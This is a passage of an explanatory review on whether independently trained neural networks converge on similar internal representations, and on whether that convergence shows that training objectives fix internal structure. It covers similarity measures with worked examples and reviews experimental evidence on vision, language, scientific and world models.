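# Representational convergence across independently trained neural networks, and whether it shows that objectives fix internal structure

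## What does it mean for an objective to fix a network's internal structure?

Several research groups have reported that as separately trained neural networks become larger or more capable, they encode the same images or sentences in more similar ways. This trend is called representational convergence. Some researchers take it as evidence that training leaves little room for variation in a network's internal structure. If they are right, someone who knows what quantity the training minimised could predict much of that structure without examining the network.

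### Networks and training

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The introduction to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* compares them to knobs. Its example is a phone that has to react when somebody says "Alexa". Nobody knows how to write rules that reliably detect the word in raw audio, which has about 44,000 samples per second. Engineers therefore write a flexible program, set its knobs at random, feed in labelled recordings, turn each knob slightly in the direction that improves the answers, and repeat. The textbook separates four ingredients of this process: the data, the model (the program with its knobs), an objective function that scores how well the model is doing, and an algorithm that adjusts the parameters to improve the score.

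The parameters sit in layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write a network with L layers as a chain of functions:

f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽²⁾ ∘ f⁽¹⁾

Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced and turns it into a new list. Each number in the new list is the activation of one unit, or neuron. The whole list for one input at one layer is an activation vector. In a layer of 4,096 units, a photograph of a dog becomes 4,096 numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A photograph of another dog may be close to that point, and a photograph of a lorry far from it. A representation is the function that assigns each input its activation vector at some layer.

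The objective is the quantity that training minimises or maximises. For a language model it is usually the error in predicting the next word; for a program that estimates house prices it may be the squared difference between the estimate and the true price. It can differ from what the engineers want. The builders of an image classifier want few mistakes, but the error rate is hard to optimise directly, so they commonly minimise a substitute. The objective's value also depends on the data, so the same next-word formula favours different parameter values on English text than on French.

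Everything else that shapes the trained network belongs to the training recipe: the architecture (the number, size and wiring of the layers), the optimiser, regularisation such as a penalty on large weights, the starting values of the parameters, and the order of the data. A random seed, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator, determines the parts of the recipe that developers leave to chance. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of language models in five sizes with ten seeds each. The seed determines the initial parameters and the data order, while the code, the dataset and the hand-chosen settings stay the same. The training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so two seeds give different sequences cut from the same documents. Two such runs are about as close as the field comes to repeating an experiment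 exactly while still varying the parts left to chance.

### The argument under test

The case for explaining networks by their objectives runs as follows.

1. Separately trained networks agree inside: their representations of the same inputs are alike.
2. The networks differed in architecture, in seed or in modality (the type of data, such as images or text).
3. Those differences cannot account for the agreement, so something the networks shared produced it.
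4. What they shared was the objective.
5. So the objective explains the internal structure, and one can account for the structure without studying the mechanism.

Step 3 relies on an old rule of causal inference: if several cases of an effect have only one circumstance in common, that circumstance is the cause. But two networks with different architectures may still share a dataset, an optimiser and a penalty on large weights, and any of these might have made them alike. A more direct objection applies to step 4, because the networks that match often had different objectives. Step 5 also claims more than the earlier steps support. If two networks match in some respects and differ in others, a common cause can explain only the respects in which they match.

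A parallel argument in neuroscience starts from the finding that networks trained on visual tasks predict recordings from the visual cortex. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, find it attractive to conclude that similar constraints shaped the networks and the brain, but they add that it is not obvious how far correlations between models and brains can support this conclusion. They ask to what extent the demand to perform a task from end to end forces the deep internal structure to be a particular way, and how many structurally distinct solutions there can be. The same questions apply to two artificial networks.

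### The strong claim and the weak claim

The conclusion in step 5 has two versions. In the strong version, the objective alone is enough, so networks trained for next-word prediction develop the same internal structure with any reasonable text, architecture and optimiser. In the weak version, the objective, data and training recipe together largely determine the internal structure, so a second run from a new seed produces a structure much like the first.

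These claims need different experiments. Suppose ten training runs differ only in their seeds. If the ten networks differ internally, that is evidence against both claims. If they are similar, that supports the weak claim but gives almost no support to the strong one, because the runs also had everything else in common. To support the strong claim, experimenters have to change the data and the architecture, keep the objective, and still find similar internal structure. They would also want to show that the similarity disappears when they change only the objective.

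Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue for understanding networks through the process that produces them. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network consists of millions of weights that nobody can read. Some skills can be reduced to a few rules, and three are enough to make a tic-tac-toe player unbeatable. Nobody has found such a list for the board game Go, and recognising everyday objects requires many specific facts about the world (balloons are rubber or foil, and children and clowns hold them) that no short formula contains. They therefore recommend focusing on the compact components, which are the architecture, loss function, learning rule and optimisation method, and treating the data as a separate, incompressible ingredient.

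That list belongs to the weak claim, since the loss function is only one of several items on it and the data supply most of the information. The proposal is also about what people can understand, which is a separate question from whether the outcome is fixed. An engineer might understand every line of the training code and still get a different internal structure from each seed. Understanding the code also falls short of the result promised in step 5. Lillicrap and Kording concede that people who know the training procedure thoroughly still cannot say how the network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing at its weights and elementary operations.

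In another version of the claim, an objective fixes internal structure to a greater or lesser degree. Yamins and Nayebi build on the contravariance principle, which Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed in 2024 as an informal, philosophical idea. According to this principle, a harder task has fewer solutions for an architecture of a given size, so any two of those solutions are more likely to resemble each other. The fewer solutions an objective has, the more it explains about how a particular network satisfies it. Because the principle assumes a fixed architecture size, it is closer to the weak claim than to the strong one.

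### Similarity and convergence

Similarity is how alike two networks' representations are at one moment, according to a stated measure. Convergence is a rise in similarity as models become larger or more capable. One can occur without the other. For example, if two small networks score 0.1 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1, and two large ones score 0.2, the representations are converging even though their similarity is low. If pairs of every size score 0.9, the networks are very similar but not converging.

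High similarity bears directly on step 1 of the argument, whereas a score that is rising but still low suggests that some constraint tightens with scale and leaves most of the structure unexplained at the sizes trained so far. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of convergence, that networks with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on one statistical model of reality. Older papers use "convergent" to mean only that finished networks are similar, which has caused some confusion.

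### The grains of agreement

"Agree inside" in step 1 can mean several things, depending on the level of detail, or grain, at which one compares the networks.

| Grain | Two networks agree when | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse geometry | the same broad groups of inputs lie near each other or far apart | the arrangement within each group |
| Fine geometry | individual inputs have the same neighbours at the same relative distances | which units carry which information |
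| Features | both respond to the same properties of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear | how later layers combine those properties |
| Algorithm | both go through the same steps from input to answer | the units and numbers that carry out each step |
| Weights | the parameters match, once one has paired up the units | nothing, if the architecture is the same |

Suppose two town libraries both keep cookery next to gardening and far from law, so their broad layouts agree. Within the cookery section, one orders books by author and the other by cuisine, so a given book has different neighbours in each library. Someone who knew only that a public library should help readers find related books could have predicted the broad layout, but not the order within the cookery section, which depends on a librarian's decision.

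The table omits agreement in outputs because, as Klabunde and colleagues stress, two networks can give the same answers but represent the inputs differently. If their answers differ, though, their representations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole discrepancy.

Units have to be paired up before comparing two networks' weights because their order within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units in a trained network, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, changes the list of parameters but leaves every output the same. A layer of 96 units has 96! possible orderings, roughly 10 to the power of 150, and an objective that scores only outputs gives them all the same score. Taken literally, the claim that an objective fixes the weights is therefore false for any ordinary network. Anyone who defends a version of the claim has to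 state which differences do not count.

Researchers differ on how closely two networks must match to count as having the same internal structure. Yamins and Nayebi call two networks weakly aligned when a linear map, plus a constant shift, turns one network's activation vectors into the other's. Each unit in the second network is then a weighted sum of units in the first and may have no single counterpart there. The map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, so the inputs closest together in one network may not be closest together in the other. Yamins and Nayebi call the networks strongly aligned when their individual units match, apart from order and scale. These terms describe how closely networks match, whereas the strong and weak claims about objectives concern why they match.

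Philosophers have long discussed how one kind of thing can have several underlying mechanisms. The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Multiple Realizability* gives temperature as an example. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, where a lattice holds the molecules in place, it corresponds to a different quantity, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. The laws of heat still hold despite these differences. Similarly, a network's objective could explain its coarse geometry even if the features and algorithms beneath it vary from run to run, but the objective would then explain only the coarse geometry.

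### Early history of the question

The question took its modern form in Li, Yosinski and colleagues' *Convergent Learning* (2015). Practitioners already knew that networks with different random starting weights tend to perform similarly. Li and colleagues asked whether such networks learn "radically different sets of features" that work equally well, or largely the same features. They called the second possibility convergent learning, and counted both matches between single units and cases where small groups of units together represented the same features. They trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on ImageNet, each from a different random initialisation, and the four ended within 0.2 percentage points of each other in accuracy. Part of their motive was practical, because engineers who split training across many machines cannot simply average the resulting parameters,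 and knowing which units correspond might help. They left other architectures and other training data to future work, so their experiment tested only the weak claim.

Five years later, *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) made three deliberately speculative claims about neural networks. The third, universality, was that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is typically a direction in a layer's activation space that responds to some property of the input, and a circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. The claim therefore covered weights as well as features, and extended to networks with different architectures and training data. Olah and colleagues called their own evidence anecdotal. In their view, correlation between two units is not enough, because a detector of fur texture and a detector of dog bodies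 would often fire together and still be different features. Better evidence would require characterising several features, showing that they form in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) later distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis, in which similarly trained models all contain the same features and circuits, from a weak form, in which they share underlying principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Olah and colleagues thought that what kind of science interpretability could be depended on whether universality was true. If it held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and look them up in each new model. If it was mostly false, they would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and hope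 that those models stopped changing every year.

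## How is the similarity of two networks' representations measured?

To compare two networks, researchers give both the same inputs and record the activation vectors at a chosen layer of each. This produces one table per network, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Comparing the tables column by column does not work, because the order of the units is arbitrary and the tables may have different numbers of columns.

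Suppose two tiny networks have two units each and receive five inputs:

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (2, −3) | (−1, 2) |
| dog | (2, −1) | (3, 2) |
| sheep | (2, 1) | (−3, 2) |
| horse | (2, 3) | (1, 2) |
| lorry | (−8, 0) | (0, −8) |

Network A's first unit separates the animals from the lorry, and its second orders the animals by size. Network B's second unit separates the animals from the lorry, and its first orders the animals by how easy they are to train. The two first units have zero correlation, and so do the two second units. A column-by-column comparison would therefore show no similarity, although both networks separate the animals from the lorry in exactly the same way.

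### Which differences to ignore

Swapping B's columns would solve the problem here. In larger networks there may be no one-to-one pairing of units, because a property can be spread over many of them. Each measure is therefore designed to give the same score when a table undergoes any change in a certain class. Klabunde and colleagues list the usual classes: reordering the units, rotating or reflecting the cloud of points, multiplying every number by the same factor, adding a constant vector to every row, and applying any invertible linear map, with or without adding a constant vector. Rotations preserve all distances and angles, whereas other linear maps can stretch the cloud.

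Researchers disagree about whether a similarity measure should ignore every invertible linear map applied to a representation. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer can undo any such map. If that layer multiplies the activations X by weights W, then replacing X with XM and W with M⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix M, leaves the output unchanged.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue against similarity measures that ignore all invertible linear maps. They prove that such a measure is useless once a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs in the comparison. If each layer's activation vectors for those inputs are linearly independent, an invertible linear map can turn one layer's activations into any other's, so all such layers get the same score. They also point out that stretching the activations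 affects training, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the data vary most. Networks with different starting weights tend to share their high-variance directions, and a measure that ignores stretching cannot distinguish a match in those directions from a match in minor ones. They recommend ignoring only rotation and uniform scaling. Klabunde and colleagues note that even rotation matters in some cases, such as when each axis has a fixed meaning like "bright" to "dark".

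### The measures

Klabunde and colleagues define 53 similarity measures and sort those that compare representations into six families, based on canonical correlation, alignment, similarity matrices, nearest neighbours, topology (such as the number of holes in the cloud of points) and descriptive statistics. Studies of convergence mostly use a few measures from the first four families, together with model stitching.

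In the formulas below, X and Y are the two tables, with each column shifted to average zero. Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Many measures start from a kernel, or similarity matrix, which records how alike each pair of inputs is within one network:

K = XXᵀ, so that Kᵢⱼ = ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩

A network's kernel is a matrix with one row and one column per input. The entry for cat and dog is the inner product of their activation vectors, which is large when the vectors are long and point the same way. The size of the matrix doesn't depend on the number of units, so kernels from networks of different widths can be compared directly.

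Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) measures how well two kernels match overall:

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two kernels, treating each kernel as one long list of numbers. In the example, YᵀX has one non-zero entry, 80, which comes from the two units that separate animals from the lorry. XᵀX and YᵀY each have two, 80 and 20. CKA is therefore 80² / (80² + 20²), or 0.94.

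Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses distances instead of inner products. It lists the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists:

RSA = corr(distances in X, distances in Y)

The analyst chooses which distance and correlation to use. With ordinary distance and rank correlation, the example scores 0.54. Rank correlation makes RSA sensitive only to the order of the distances, as *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) points out. RSA and CKA become equivalent with an extra centring step, according to *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025).

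Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of units in each network such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible:

ρ₁ = max over a, b of corr(Xa, Yb)

CCA then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. In the example, the correlation is 1 for animals against lorry and 0 for the remaining direction, so the average is 0.5. CCA counts both directions equally, whereas CKA gives far more weight to the direction with the larger variance.

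Procrustes distance measures how far apart the two clouds of points remain after the best possible rotation Q:

d = min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖

Scaling both tables to size 1 first makes the Procrustes distance range from 0 for a perfect match to about 1.41, and in the example it is 0.63. Yamins and Nayebi relate this distance to CKA through the singular values of YᵀX, which measure the strength of each shared direction. Procrustes adds these values, while CKA adds their squares and so depends more heavily on the strongest directions.

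The mutual k-nearest-neighbour score considers only which inputs are close together. If S_X(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in the first network, and S_Y(i) the same for the second, then

m = average over i of |S_X(i) ∩ S_Y(i)| / k

For k = 2 and ordinary distance, the example works out as follows:

| Input | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | dog, sheep | sheep, horse | 1 of 2 |
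| dog | cat, sheep | horse, cat | 1 of 2 |
| sheep | dog, horse | cat, horse | 1 of 2 |
| horse | sheep, dog | cat, dog | 1 of 2 |
| lorry | dog, sheep | cat, horse | 0 of 2 |

The score is (½ + ½ + ½ + ½ + 0) / 5 = 0.4. With only four candidates per input, two random lists would share half their members on average, so 0.4 does not indicate agreement. A variant, k-NN Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared inputs by the number that appear in either list, which gives 0.27 for the same data. Scores are therefore not comparable between papers that use different formulas or different values of k.

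Huh and colleagues adopted the mutual nearest-neighbour score after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. They argue that the precise similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. For vision models, they used 10 nearest neighbours (k = 10) and 1,000 images. The score can also compare networks across modalities. One network receives pictures and the other receives their captions, and the researchers compare the neighbour lists for each picture and its caption.

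### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers take the early layers of network f and the late layers of network g, and join them with a small trainable map h:

F = g_late ∘ h ∘ f_early

Model stitching joins part of one network to part of another through a trainable map. Researchers freeze both networks, train only the map, and compare the stitched network's accuracy with that of one of the original networks. The map is usually simple, such as a linear function applied to each token of text, because a powerful map could do much of the task itself. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed the method in 2015. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) links stitching to kernel measures of similarity by bounding the stitched network's error in terms of kernel alignment.

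A successful stitch does not show that the two networks perform the task in the same way, as *Model Alignment Search* (2025) argues. Training h to maximise accuracy on the task may lead it to produce activations that g never produces by itself. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) cites this result and notes that training h to reproduce g's own activations is often more reliable for analysis. In experiments with planted shortcuts, which are superficial cues that give away the answer, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) found that ordinary stitching tended to exploit them. The map can also succeed by producing only a few adequate activation patterns for each behaviour.

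### Stretching one axis

Now multiply the first unit of network B by 5, so that the cat moves from (−1, 2) to (−5, 2) and the dog from (3, 2) to (15, 2). If the next layer divides its weights from that unit by 5, the network's outputs stay exactly the same. The scores against network A do not all stay the same:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| RSA | 0.54 | −0.45 |
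| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0.63 | 1.16 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Mean canonical correlation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of A's variance that a linear map from B predicts | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Share of B's variance that a linear map from A predicts | 0.8 | 0.14 |

The neighbour score falls because the lorry is now closer to the dog than the cat is, and closer to the sheep than the horse is. CCA is unaffected by stretching by design, while linear prediction is unaffected only if the stretching is in the network used to predict the other. A fully trained linear stitch from B into A's late layers would perform as well as before, since the map h can shrink the stretched unit back to its original scale.

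Yamins and Nayebi prove that linear CKA close to 1 implies high Procrustes similarity and high linear predictability, but that high linear predictability does not guarantee high CKA. Successful linear prediction or stitching is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than CKA near 1.

### What a high score entails

| Measure | A perfect score means | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, Procrustes | all distances between inputs match, up to one overall scale | which units carry which information |
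| RSA with rank correlation | all pairs of inputs fall in the same order of distance | the sizes of the distances |
| CCA, at equal widths | an invertible linear map turns one table into the other | distances, neighbours and the importance of each direction |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | every input has the same k neighbours | the distances, and the layout of groups that lie far apart |
| Stitching | g's late layers can do their task from f's activations | information the task does not need, and how each network computes |

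Real comparisons almost never give perfect scores, and scores just below perfect are hard to interpret. Klabunde and colleagues point out that a cosine of 0.95 still corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees. In the worked example, CKA is 0.94 even though the two networks' orderings of the four animals are uncorrelated. One large shared distinction is enough to produce that score, so a high CKA is good evidence of shared coarse geometry but weak evidence about fine geometry. The neighbour score can miss differences in coarse geometry. Two networks could form the same three tight groups of inputs, arrange the groups quite differently, and still agree on every neighbour.

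These scores also don't identify which properties two networks share. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) describes CCA and CKA as coarse geometric views for this reason. Supporting a claim about shared features requires tools that pick out individual features.

### Similar outputs and similar representations

Functional similarity is how alike two networks' outputs are, and representational similarity is how alike their activations are at some layer. Functional similarity is easier to measure because outputs have fixed meanings. The output for "cat" means the same thing in both classifiers, so the measure does not have to ignore rotations or reorderings. One common measure is disagreement, the share of inputs on which two classifiers give different answers. It needs to be read alongside accuracy, which limits how much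 two classifiers can disagree. If each is wrong on 10% of inputs, they may disagree on 0% to 20% of inputs.

Neither representational nor functional similarity guarantees the other. CKA can fall sharply while outputs stay the same, as the stretched network B shows. Davari and co-authors showed in 2023 that CKA can take almost any value without a material change in what a network computes, according to the review of earlier work in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026). Some theorems do state special conditions under which matching outputs guarantee matching representations. Klabunde and colleagues class stitching as a functional measure because it compares outputs, even though it tests an internal layer.

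### How far the measures disagree

Sometimes the choice of measure makes little difference. When Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models, most of the measures they tried correlated strongly with each other. But the result depended more on the measure when they compared vision models with language models.

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested how well four measures separate families of vision models. Their 35 models varied in architecture and in whether they were trained with labels. For each measure they calculated d′, the gap between the average scores within and across families, in units of standard deviation. RSA scored 3.95, a method that matches individual units 3.59, Procrustes 3.03 and unrestricted linear prediction 2.02. A later paper from the same group, *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*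 (2025), reports 3.91 for CKA. The more flexible a fitted map is, the less it distinguishes networks of different designs, so a study that relies on flexible maps will tend to find more agreement across all networks. The test assumes that different families have different representations. If networks of different designs had converged, an accurate measure would score badly, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge in part.

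The choice of inputs can matter even more than the choice of measure. Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations of speech in fifteen languages with the known acoustic layout of vowels. On RSA, trained speech and audio models scored 0.0545 higher than simple sound-processing features, about 11% of the distance between an untrained network's score and a perfect one. CKA and Procrustes gave a gap of the same sign and order of magnitude. Changing which vowels were compared, but not how many, moved that gap by more than two and a half times its size. In the five-input example, removing the lorry likewise lowers the CKA between networks A and B from 0.94 to 0.

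## What is the evidence that representations converge as models grow?

Researchers have had evidence for about a decade that separately trained networks resemble each other, but the evidence that larger or more capable networks resemble each other more is newer. Much of this newer evidence follows the design that Huh and colleagues used in 2024.

### Earlier results

In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014), Lenc and Vedaldi stitched a network trained on ImageNet (photographs labelled by object) to one trained on Places (photographs labelled by scene), and the combined network still performed well. Early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. In 2021 Bansal and co-authors varied the objective instead and found that self-supervised networks, which learn from images without human labels, were closely compatible with networks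 trained on labels. They also named the "Anna Karenina scenario", in which all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way.

Moschella and co-authors' *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) removed the need for a trained map. The method describes each input by its cosine similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, called anchors. If two networks place inputs at the same angles to one another, these lists of similarities will match even when the networks use different coordinates. A decoder trained to read the lists can then work with an encoder it was never trained with. In one demonstration, an encoder trained on English text worked with a decoder trained on French. The method depends on a correspondence between the two sets of data, and the paper's conclusion claims success only where one exists.

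These experiments measured similarity at one moment. Kornblith and colleagues (2019) and Roeder and colleagues (2021) also reported that similarity increased with model and dataset size.

### Seventy-eight vision models

Huh and colleagues took 78 vision models, nearly all of them already trained, and tested whether the better ones had more similar representations. They measured performance with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark, 19 image-classification tasks that the models had not been trained for. They left each model's representation unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on top of it. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. They sorted the models into bins by the share of tasks solved and computed the average mutual nearest-neighbour score between models in the same bin, using images from Places-365.

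The bins of more capable models had higher average alignment scores. Huh and colleagues also mapped the models in two dimensions, where the strong ones formed a tight cluster and the weak ones were scattered.

The sample limits what this result can support, because the models differed mostly in their training data. Forty-nine were ResNet-18s, small convolutional networks trained with the same contrastive objective, which rewards a network for giving similar vectors to two altered copies of one image and different vectors to different images. Their training images ranged from ordinary photographs to synthetic pictures. Another 11 were larger ResNets, also trained contrastively on various image sets, and one was an untrained ResNet. Only the remaining 17, all vision transformers, varied much in objective. A network trained on synthetic pictures is likely to do badly on photographs and also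 to represent them unusually, which would produce some of the trend even if networks had no general tendency to converge. The bins also rank models by competence, which is only loosely related to size.

### Pictures and their captions

The better-known experiment compared networks trained on different kinds of data. Huh and colleagues computed the neighbour score between vision transformers and language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The language models were from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models had been trained to classify images, fill in hidden patches, produce consistent features without labels (DINOv2), or match images with captions (CLIP).

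The researchers had to make some measurement choices to get a signal. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They also averaged a language model's activations over all the words of the caption, because the activations at the last word alone showed no strong alignment.

Each language model's score was 1 minus its bits per byte, the average number of bits it needs to encode one byte of text. Better predictors need fewer bits and so score higher. Alignment with the vision models rose roughly linearly with this score, and better vision models also aligned more closely with the language models. CLIP models had the highest alignment, as expected, since their training used captions. Their alignment dropped after further training on ImageNet labels, so changing the objective and data late in training was enough to affect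 alignment.

Language models that aligned more closely with DINOv2 also did better on two text-only tests. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, accuracy rose linearly with alignment. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy stayed low at first and then climbed steeply as alignment increased. Since better language models score higher on almost everything, these correlations add little evidence beyond the main trend.

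The highest cross-modal score was about 0.16, roughly sixteen times the 0.01 expected from unrelated representations with ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs. Even so, more than eight in ten neighbours did not match. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this gap is noise or a sign of "poor alignment with major differences left to explain". Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) report in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the score falls as the pool of possible neighbours grows, and that the trend towards convergence flattens for recent language models. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that convergence of the overall geometry remains an open question.

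Huh and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on what the networks might be converging on. They took images with very detailed descriptions and had a language model summarise each description at several lengths. Alignment between the vision and language models rose with caption length. This fits the idea that short captions lower the score by omitting much of what is in the picture, although longer captions would also raise the score if they merely gave the language model more surface detail to match.

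In the other experiment, the researchers counted how often pairs of colours occurred within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and built a layout in which colours that often occur together are close. They built two more layouts from the vectors that language models assign to 20 colour words. All three roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. The image layout was made without a neural network, so the result shows that the statistics of images and of text contain similar information about colour. The paper's mathematical argument, which is based on how often observations occur together, depends on shared statistics of this kind.

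### The limits that Huh and colleagues list

Huh and colleagues acknowledge many limitations. Some information exists in only one modality. A description cannot convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, for example, and a picture cannot easily convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Their mathematical argument also holds strictly only when every type of observation preserves all the information about the underlying event. They therefore suggest a weaker hypothesis, that two networks align up to a limit set by the information their inputs share and by each network's capacity.

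"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" does not find the same convergence in every field. Robotics has no standard way to represent the state of the world, partly because robots are slow and expensive and so produce little data. Systems built for one narrow purpose might never converge, since a shortcut that ignores most of reality can be the most efficient solution.

Huh and colleagues also caution that networks may be alike because their designers made similar choices, which would weaken the case that objectives fix internal structure. AI developers often try to imitate human abilities, and they favour designs that run well on the available hardware. Huh and colleagues propose three other causes of convergence (more general tasks, larger capacity and a bias towards simple solutions), but a survey of existing models cannot separate the effects of these from those of the designers' choices.

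### Translating text embeddings without paired examples

A text-embedding model turns a passage into a single vector, which a search engine can use to find passages with similar meanings. Vectors from two such models are normally incompatible. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a system that translates between them without any examples of the same text embedded by both models.

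They took two sets of a million short passages, with no passage in common, and embedded one set with model A and the other with model B. A translator network then had to meet several demands at once:

- vectors translated from A must be indistinguishable, to a second network trained to spot the difference, from real vectors of B;
- a vector translated to B and back must return to where it started;
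- passages that were close together before translation must stay close together after it.

To test the translator, Jha and colleagues embedded new passages with both models. They counted a translation as correct if the real B vector closest to it, among 8,192 candidates, came from the same passage.

| Test | Share correct, lowest to highest pair |
|---|---|
| Models built on different base networks, passages like those in training | 0.82 to 1.00 |
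| Models built on the same base network (BERT), passages like those in training | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Different base networks, tweets (800 candidates) | 0.53 to 1.00 |
| Different base networks, medical records | 0.01 to 0.60 |
| To or from CLIP's text embeddings | 0.00 to 0.72 |

The pairs built on BERT are poor evidence of convergence, because their vectors matched almost perfectly before any translation, presumably because the models had inherited BERT's coordinates. The pairs with different base networks are much more informative, since their untranslated vectors matched only at chance. Picking the right passage out of 8,192 also requires the two models to agree on more than broad topics, which would only have put a translated vector in the right region.

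The models varied in base network, training data and, somewhat, in age. They shared a modality, and Jha and colleagues state their hypothesis for networks with the same objective. This is close to the experiment needed to test the strong claim. But Jha and colleagues used existing models, so they did not control how much the training data overlapped, and they did not run the corresponding test in which only the objective changes. Their comparisons with CLIP come closest to that test. Translation to or from CLIP almost completely failed for two of the five partner models, but CLIP also differs from the others in its data and vector length.

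The method is fragile. Removing any one of the main requirements on the translator cut the share of correct matches for one pair from 0.91 to zero, and the researchers had to train several translators and keep the best. Failures on the medical records could therefore come from the translator or from real differences between the models. The experiment shows similarity, but most of the models had between 109 and 278 million parameters, so it doesn't establish whether similarity increases with scale.

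### Molecules, materials and galaxies

In the sciences, researchers can rank models by how well they predict a measured or simulated quantity. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models that take in molecules written as strings of letters, three-dimensional positions of atoms, protein sequences, protein structures or ordinary text. Models with the same type of input were the most alike. String-based and position-based models also agreed to some extent, and their agreement was higher than the highest reported between vision and language models. The small molecules in this test varied little from their lowest-energy shapes, so the strings already contained most of the information in the positions. Models of protein sequences and of protein structures agreed almost twice as closely as the best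 pairs of string-based and position-based models.

Edamadaka and colleagues tested for convergence among models that predict a material's energy from the positions of its atoms. The smaller a model's error, the more its representation resembled that of the best model, UMA Medium. The models broadly shared an objective but varied in architecture, size and data. However, UMA Medium's training data included OMat24, the dataset that supplied the test materials. Other models trained on OMat24 would tend both to predict those energies well and to resemble UMA Medium, so shared data could account for part of the trend.

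The paper's other findings strengthen that worry. On familiar materials, two models with different architectures and the same training data were more alike than two models with the same architecture and different data. Nearly all the models did badly on large molecules unlike anything in their training data. Yet their representations of these molecules contained almost the same information and grouped by architecture, so their agreement was a sign of shared failure. Conversely, one model, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but resembled the other good models only weakly.

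In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested eleven families of models on galaxies without training them further. Most of the models had been trained on everyday images. For each model, the researchers measured how well a linear readout could recover a galaxy's mass, distance (through redshift) and rate of star formation. Larger models did better, and models that did better also shared more nearest neighbours with the rest, with a rank correlation of about 0.45 across architectures. CKA showed no such trend. The neighbour result held even between the image models and a separate model that processed the galaxies' spectra, which record brightness at each wavelength.

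Neighbour scores rose with model size in 60 of 96 comparisons, where chance would give 48, but two families broke the pattern. In the DINOv3 family, scores rose in only 9 of 27 comparisons. Its smaller models learn by imitating one large "teacher" model, and as they grew, they resembled the teacher more and models from other families less. In PaliGemma, which joins a vision network to a language network, only the language part grows, and the larger versions recovered no more physics than the smaller ones. Borrell and colleagues conclude that convergence depends on the training target and on where the extra capacity is added, so parameter count cannot predict it.

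### World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, ran a more controlled experiment than the surveys above. They trained predictors with the same transformer design on the same five simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze or pushing an object, and varied only the frozen vision network that supplied each predictor's input. The objective always had the same form, which was to minimise the squared error in predicting the next frame's features. But those features came from the frozen vision network, so each predictor had a different target.

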